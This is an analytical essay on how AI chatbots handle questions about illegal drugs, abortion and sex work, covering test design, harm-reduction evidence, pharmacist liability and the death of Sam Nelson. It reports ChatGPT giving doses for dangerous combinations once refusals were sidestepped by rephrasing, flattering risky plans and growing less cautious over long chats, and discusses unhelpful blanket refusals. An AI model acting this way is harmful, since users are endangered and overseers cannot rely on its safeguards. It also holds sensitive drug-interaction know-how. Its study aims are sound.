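The best test would use pairs of questions that have the same correct answer but differ in legal status or stigma. For example, doctors use mifepristone and misoprostol for both abortion and early miscarriage, in much the same doses. A tester could ask how much bleeding is too much after taking the pills for a miscarriage, and then after taking them for an abortion at the same stage. Another pair could ask how soon someone must start HIV-preventing medicine after a condom breaks with a client, and then after one breaks on a date. The limit is 72 hours in both cases. If a model answers one question in a pair well and the other badly, missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

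Such pairs would show whether models treat stigmatised people differently, but not whether prohibition has left gaps in the models' knowledge. To test that, the tester would need pairs of different substances, one banned and one legal, with similar effects and similar numbers of users. Matching them on the amount of text about each would be a mistake in the main comparison, because a ban may limit what models learn by reducing that text. The tester could separately count the pages about each substance in an open corpus, to see how much of any gap in performance the difference in page counts explains.

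Only the pairs where the model gets exactly one question right count towards a gap. Suppose that out of 400 pairs, a model gets only the ordinary question right in 60 and only the restricted one right in 40. The difference in accuracy is (60 − 40)/400, or five percentage points. The standard test for paired answers gives (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Detecting a gap of the size that Garg and Fetzer's results do not rule out would therefore take several hundred pairs for each subject, far more than the 12 or 14 questions that some studies of abortion and injecting have used.

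The tester should also include pairs of ordinary medicines, where no gap should appear. Rayeed and colleagues ran a check of this kind by applying their method to two kinds of benefit, and found no difference. Half the questions on each side should have "safe" as the right answer. A panel of pharmacologists, clinicians and harm-reduction workers could write the answer key and drop any question they disagreed on.

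Asking about different countries in the same language would help separate the effect of law from that of language. Abortion is legal on request in early pregnancy in Argentina and banned in El Salvador, and people in both countries speak Spanish. The medical part of an answer should be the same for both countries even though the legal part differs. Comparisons between languages also have to account for models being worse in some languages on every subject. On officially approved health claims, mostly about food, Garg and Fetzer found about 97% accuracy in English and 89% in Persian, a drop of eight points. If accuracy on abortion were 90% in English and 80% in Persian, the drop would be ten points, and only two of those would be specific to abortion.

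For every answer, the tester should record whether the model refused, the direction of any error, and the model's confidence. Kousar and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and for open models also recorded the probability of the chosen answer. Five runs per question would be a sensible minimum, and some should be in the consumer app. Some questions should be asked on behalf of a friend, since ChatGPT's health mode did not activate for the eight questions in Pu and colleagues' set that concerned someone else.

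If a gap appeared, the tester could repeat the questions with a passage that states the answer. Rayeed and colleagues found that models used a stated danger just as well as a stated benefit, which suggests that their main problem with dangers was missing facts. If adding the passage closed the gap for illegal drugs, the likely cause would be that the model lacked the knowledge or failed to recall it. If the gap remained, the tester could compare an open model before and after safety training to see whether the training had caused it.

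## What harm reduction and public health ask of an answer

A chatbot that answered every drug question with "illegal drugs can be dangerous" would make no factual errors but would be almost useless. Public-health bodies have spent decades working out what people need, besides accuracy, from advice on restricted subjects. They wrote their principles for clinics, leaflets and outreach workers, but most apply fairly directly to a chatbot.

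### The principles

The National Harm Reduction Coalition judges success by the quality of people's lives and not necessarily by whether they stop using drugs. It asks services not to judge or coerce people and to give people who use drugs a real say in programmes meant for them. The *Evidence brief* (2026) from New Zealand's Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission finds similar ideas across the field, such as valuing any improvement and leaving the person in control. Abstinence can still be the goal if the person has chosen it.

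A chatbot that followed these principles would answer the question without first demanding that the user stop, and it wouldn't have to approve of the user's plan. The Coalition also refuses to play down danger, so a friendly reply that leaves out a lethal risk violates its principles as much as a lecture does.

The World Health Organization's 2022 guideline on abortion care recommends that people have the option of managing their own abortion with pills in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. They need accurate information, good-quality medicines and access to a health worker if they want one. The information should cover what will happen, how much pain and bleeding to expect, how to recognise a complication and where to go for help.

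### From services to advice

Most of the evidence for harm reduction comes from services that hand people something. The Commission rates the evidence for needle and syringe programmes as high, and estimates that they return $6.79 for every dollar spent. In 2014 Esther Aspinall and colleagues pooled studies of people who inject drugs. In the better studies, those who used needle programmes had a 58% lower risk of HIV (95% confidence interval 19% to 78%). Across all the studies the risk was 34% lower, and the confidence interval just included no effect.

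The Commission rates the evidence for naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, as moderate. It is confident that naloxone works but less sure how large the benefit is, because researchers can't ethically withhold it from a comparison group. Alexander Walley and colleagues studied 19 Massachusetts communities where a programme trained bystanders to respond to overdoses and gave them naloxone. Opioid overdose death rates were 27% lower with some enrolment, and 46% lower with the highest enrolment, than with none.

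Some economists are more skeptical of harm reduction. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found that American laws widening access to naloxone did not reduce deaths on average, and that opioid-related emergency visits rose. Analisa Packham found that new syringe exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but increased opioid deaths. These effects are hard to isolate because fentanyl was spreading unevenly across the country in those years. Other analyses link naloxone laws to 9% to 11% lower opioid death rates, and the Commission found no evidence that naloxone increases risky drug use.

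None of these results shows that a chatbot's advice saves lives. A sterile needle prevents infection whether or not its user understands why, and naloxone works on someone who is unconscious. A chatbot provides only advice, which may be wrong and which the user has to read, believe and act on, perhaps while intoxicated. Some of the benefit in Massachusetts may have come from the training, but the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the naloxone.

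Drug checking is a closer comparison because it mainly gives people information. The Commission rates the evidence as moderate and is most confident that people change their behaviour after getting a result. Evidence of a direct effect on health is weak. A checking service also tests the actual pill, which a chatbot can't do.

The best precedent for offering only advice may come from Uruguay. In the early 2000s, when abortion was illegal there in most cases, doctors in Montevideo began counselling women who intended to have one anyway. They explained the risks of each method, including misoprostol, and saw the women again afterwards, but did not supply the pills. Deaths from unsafe abortion fell sharply over the following years. Misoprostol was also becoming easier to get, and the doctors could examine the women, so the advice can't explain the whole decline. Still, Uruguay's experience makes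 it plausible that frank information about an illegal act can prevent deaths.

### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student from California, died on 31 May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave journalists his ChatGPT logs, and SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes 18 months of them.

In November 2023 Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would get him high, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose and could find little information online. ChatGPT refused and told him to see a health professional. Nelson replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

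The refusals did not last. In February 2025 he asked about taking a high dose of Xanax, a benzodiazepine, with cannabis, and ChatGPT warned him that this was unsafe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it gave him specific instructions. Another time, it encouraged his plan to take more cough syrup the next time he wanted to hallucinate, and praised his "good harm reduction instincts".

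Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that Nelson had taken an enormous quantity of Xanax. ChatGPT correctly called this a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help, but its answers became less cautious over the next ten hours. Nelson apparently took kratom and Xanax together, then asked whether the mixture could blur his vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT told him that the effect was normal and would probably wear off. It said the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but did not mention that this could be the start of a fatal overdose. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

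Shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a small amount of Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said he should take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol. It then suggested a dose and offered to help with further combinations if he still felt sick. His mother found him not breathing that afternoon. Toxicologists found alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a mixture that probably slowed his breathing until it stopped.

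The logs and toxicology show what ChatGPT wrote and which drugs were in his body, but they don't establish that its last reply caused his death. He had been drinking, so he did not meet ChatGPT's condition about alcohol, and he may have taken 7-OH, a stronger relative of kratom. He had also combined kratom with Xanax before. But a condition about alcohol does little to protect someone who may be too drunk to follow it, and Smolin faulted the chatbot for not asking the follow-up questions a clinician would.

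Turner-Scott and Nelson's stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. They blame GPT-4o, which they say began coaching Nelson in 2024 after an earlier version had refused. They want damages and a court order pausing OpenAI's health products. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), the main target is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had announced that January.

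Some public claims go beyond what is in the logs. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of the family's lawyers says that ChatGPT did not give even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal. In the logs, ChatGPT did call the mix dangerous. "Dangerous" is weaker than "fatal", so the lawyer may be literally right, but anyone who read only his statement would probably conclude that ChatGPT gave no warning at all.

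OpenAI called the death heartbreaking but has not accepted liability. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the exchanges took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that the company has since improved the chatbot's responses in acute situations.

No ruling on the family's claims appears to have been published by early December 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California has combined other suits over GPT-4o into a single proceeding in San Francisco, but it is unclear whether the Nelson case has joined them. In September, Turner-Scott raised the question of who is responsible for such advice with Congress, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026). A later suit makes a similar claim of unlicensed practice over a legal medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy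 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her anti-seizure drug.

### Duties borrowed from pharmacists

If these cases reach judgment, courts will have to decide what a chatbot's maker owes someone who asks about drugs. American law on pharmacists is a starting point, because pharmacists also give drug information to people who will rely on it.

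In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania patient was poisoned by a headache medicine whose instructions gave no maximum dose. The court held that the pharmacy should have noticed the omission and checked, and the jury assigned it 65% of the fault. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacist overrode a computer alert about a customer's allergy. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn, since the pharmacy already had the information and a warning would have taken little effort. *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), an Indiana case, recognised a duty to stop refilling a prescription when the customer is using a dangerous drug much too fast.

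In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), a Massachusetts court held CVS responsible because it had chosen to give a customer a list of side effects but left out a serious one.

All these duties seem to fit the Nelson case. ChatGPT already had the information about kratom because Nelson had just typed it, and months of logs showed his drug use escalating. Its warning was incomplete and may have led him to think it had already taken the danger into account. Together, the cases support a middle course between refusing everything and answering everything. A chatbot would decline to give doses for dangerous combinations but still explain the danger accurately, without scolding, and tell the user where to get help. It would admit its limits and keep no more personal data than safety requires.

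The analogy fails in several places, though. Refusal is a much weaker safeguard for a chatbot than for a pharmacist, because a pharmacist can withhold the drug, while the chatbot's user already has it. Pharmacists also know exactly what they are dispensing, and usually to whom, but a chatbot has only the user's word for what a street drug is, how much the person took and how old they are.

The duty to notice patterns also conflicts with the duty to keep little data. Nelson's pattern stretched over 18 months, so a chatbot with no access to past conversations could not have detected it. But storing every conversation would create a detailed record of crimes, which many people who ask a chatbot about drugs are trying to avoid.

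Pharmacist law could even encourage needless refusals unless courts or legislators also penalize them. In *Cottam*, CVS was liable because it had volunteered information but left some out, so a cautious company might conclude that volunteering nothing is safest.

For questions about illegal drugs, the most useful precedent is *Conant v. Walters* (2002), in which a federal appeals court barred the government from punishing doctors for recommending marijuana. The court distinguished between discussing or recommending a drug, which the First Amendment protects, and helping a patient obtain it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could explain drug interactions, overdose signs and drug-checking kits, but not where to buy heroin or how to make it.

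*Conant* protects less than this suggests. It shielded licensed doctors from the government, but it doesn't stop a grieving family from suing over careless advice. It is also hard to reconcile with the product-liability theory behind many of the lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, a Florida judge let such claims proceed and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Anyone who relies on both cases has to explain why the output is speech when the government tries to ban it but a product when a family sues. One could argue that users have a right to receive information even if chatbots have no right to speak, but no court appears to have applied that argument to drug advice.

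### Three replies to one question

Suppose someone writes that they take an antidepressant, have an ecstasy pill for tonight, and want to know whether it's dangerous.

A refusal might read, "I can't help with illegal drugs. Please speak to a healthcare professional." Nothing in it is false, but few people can reach a doctor on a Friday night, and the user still doesn't know that some antidepressants make ecstasy far more dangerous than others do.

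A permissive reply might be: "Lots of people do this and they're fine. You might not feel it as much, so take a bit more if you need to." The first sentence is roughly true for people on the common antidepressants, which makes the reply persuasive. But following it could kill someone on a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, and the advice to take more is dangerous for everyone.

A harm-reduction reply could run as follows:

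> It depends on the antidepressant, and the name should be on the packet. If it's a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, such as phenelzine, tranylcypromine or moclobemide, I strongly advise against taking ecstasy. The combination can kill, and with some of these medicines the danger lasts about two weeks after the last tablet. With common antidepressants like sertraline, serious reactions seem to be rare, but the evidence is weak and I can't tell you it's safe. You may feel the ecstasy less than your friends do, but I advise against taking more to make up for it or skipping your antidepressant. The pill might not be MDMA, so it's safer to get it tested if you can, and not to take it alone. Anyone who gets very hot, confused or stiff, starts jerking or has a seizure needs an ambulance, and the crew will need to know what they took. A poison centre can answer questions tonight. I'm an AI and can't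 examine you. Which antidepressant is it?

The reply puts the lethal case first because someone who is about to go out may read only the first few lines. It states that case firmly and expresses doubt only about the part that is uncertain. The question about the missing detail comes last, so a user who never answers it has already had the warning. A friend with no medical training could spot the warning signs it lists.

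The answer contains no dose. Harm-reduction workers sometimes discuss amounts, and someone who will take a drug anyway may be safer with a sound figure than with a guess. But the models in HRIPBench were poor at quantities even when they had the source text, and a figure is of little use if nobody knows what is in the pill. Some combinations are unsafe at any dose. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to pass on a published figure from a named service where one exists, and never to calculate its own.

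ChatGPT answered Nelson's last question with a warning and then a dose. A good reply would have asked directly whether he had been drinking, explained that drugs that slow breathing are more dangerous together, and warned that nausea after kratom could itself be a sign of poisoning. It would have told him not to take the Xanax, to wake someone in the house and to call poison control.

No one yet knows whether refusals do more harm than imperfect answers. Testers have counted how often some models decline drug questions, but no published study appears to have measured what people do next. When ChatGPT refused, Nelson rephrased his questions until it answered, but one person's logs aren't enough to tell what is typical. Researchers could start by showing people who use drugs one of the three replies above, chosen at random, asking what they would do, and contacting them again a week later.

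### Abortion and sex work

The same elements suit a question from someone who has taken abortion pills at home and is frightened by the bleeding. A good reply would explain that heavy bleeding and clots are normal for several hours, then give the signs that need urgent care, including extreme bleeding, a lasting fever, severe pain that medicine doesn't relieve, and pain on one side or in the shoulder, which could mean an ectopic pregnancy. Fear of the police may keep someone at home, so the reply should also say that doctors treat these complications the same way as those of a miscarriage.

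That fear has some basis. In Nebraska, prosecutors used Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter as evidence about an illegal abortion in 2022. A careful chatbot would therefore avoid asking for details it doesn't need and mention that companies may have to hand over chat records.

A sex worker whose condom broke with a client most urgently needs to know that HIV-preventing medicine must be started within 72 hours, and the sooner the better. The reply should include where to get it at night, mention emergency contraception if pregnancy is possible, and make clear that nobody can judge the risk precisely without knowing the client's HIV status. The person didn't ask for advice to leave sex work, and receiving it may discourage them from asking another question before the 72 hours are up.

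### Objections

Many people fear that this sort of advice encourages drug use. The Commission considers this criticism of harm-reduction services unsupported by evidence, but concedes that it still carries political and moral weight. The fear is better founded for chatbots. ChatGPT cheered Nelson on and suggested music to go with the drugs, which a needle exchange wouldn't do. When it praised his "harm reduction instincts", it used the field's vocabulary to endorse taking more. This is a good reason to train chatbots not to flatter users or cheer them on, but it doesn't justify withholding a list of overdose symptoms.

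Children are a harder problem. In 2025, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders, alcohol and drugs. They judged 53% of the 1,200 replies to their 60 prompts harmful. A simple excuse, such as that the information was for a presentation, often got past a refusal. One supposed 13-year-old boy received a party plan that combined alcohol with ecstasy and cocaine, which harm-reduction workers wouldn't defend. The group wrote the prompts and decided what counted as harmful, so the percentage doesn't show how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful replies.

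OpenAI has since added rules for teenagers and software that estimates a user's age. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes the failure of a similar safeguard, which was meant to tell parents when a child is at risk of suicide. Age limits may be sensible for advice on how to take a drug, but not for emergencies, because a 14-year-old whose friend won't wake up needs the same instructions as an adult. They also wouldn't have protected Nelson, who was 18 when he first asked about kratom.

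A chatbot can't know what a street drug contains, and even a perfect account of MDMA is little use if the pill is something else. This is a good reason to avoid giving precise doses and to tell people to have a sample checked. By August 2024 at least 46 American states had legalised fentanyl test strips, which many had previously banned as drug paraphernalia. A chatbot that recommends the strips should also explain that they don't measure how much fentanyl is present, can miss some related drugs, and can give a false positive if the sample is too concentrated.

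The Nelson logs give the most support to the objection that long conversations make a chatbot less cautious. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange gets longer. ChatGPT could also draw on Nelson's earlier chats, and he had filled its memory by the time he died. Each less cautious answer may have made another more likely, because the model continued in the tone already set.

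A harm-reduction policy does not by itself prevent this decline, and may be more vulnerable to it than a policy of refusal because it allows the conversation to continue. One remedy is to have a separate program check each new reply as if it were the first, while still taking account of which drugs the person has mentioned. Another is to bring in a human when someone keeps returning to the same drugs. Most published tests of drug advice use single questions, so they would not detect the decline.

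### Chatbots built for the purpose

Some harm-reduction organisations have built narrower chatbots. Cranstoun's Drugbot sorts each question into a category, such as dosage or method of use, and answers from material selected for that category. Its makers tested it with more than 20,000 messages, according to TalkingDrugs. They first limited it to professionals, then released a public version in December 2023 with a way to send anonymous feedback. Filter reports that Drugbot won't discuss buying or making drugs, and that it directs people to human help if they mention wounds, injecting for the first time or signs of an overdose. Cranstoun added a tool for finding local services after users asked for one.

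The Australian Alcohol and Drug Foundation launched a chatbot called dib in May 2025, which drug clinicians and people who had used drugs tested. Dib draws only on the foundation's website, so its errors are easier to trace than those of Drugbot, whose sources include Wikipedia. However, dib can't help with anything the foundation hasn't written about.

On WhatsApp, users of Argentina's Toxibot can look up photographs, weights and test results that drug-checking groups have sent it for particular pills. Neither ChatGPT nor a website of general advice can offer this. A match doesn't guarantee that a user's pill has the same contents as the tested one, since pills that look identical can differ. Toxibot also passes some questions to a version of ChatGPT, and its makers warn that they don't control those replies.

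Wang and colleagues, who built HRIPBench, also held a workshop with academics, harm-reduction practitioners and a moderator of an online drug forum (*Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice*, 2025). The participants saw promise in chatbots that could respond immediately, in many languages and with less stigma, but they worried about missing context and wanted clear limits on what a chatbot would attempt. The paper recommends designing such tools with people who use drugs. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs called for the same in comments to Filter, and also wanted people to monitor the replies.

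Vetted sources reduce one kind of error, and in HRIPBench, retrieval improved most models' answers on safety limits. A narrow chatbot may also be less likely to become a user's best friend, as Turner-Scott says ChatGPT became her son's. But people have to know the narrow chatbot exists, and they already have ChatGPT on their phones.

Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether any of these chatbots reduces harm. About 30,000 people used Toxibot in its first year, with peaks at weekends and during festivals, so there is clearly demand, but usage figures can't show whether anyone took less, had a pill tested or called an ambulance sooner. A practical test would be for organisers to advertise the chatbot at some festivals and not at others, chosen at random, and compare how many people visited the drug-checking tent or needed medical help.
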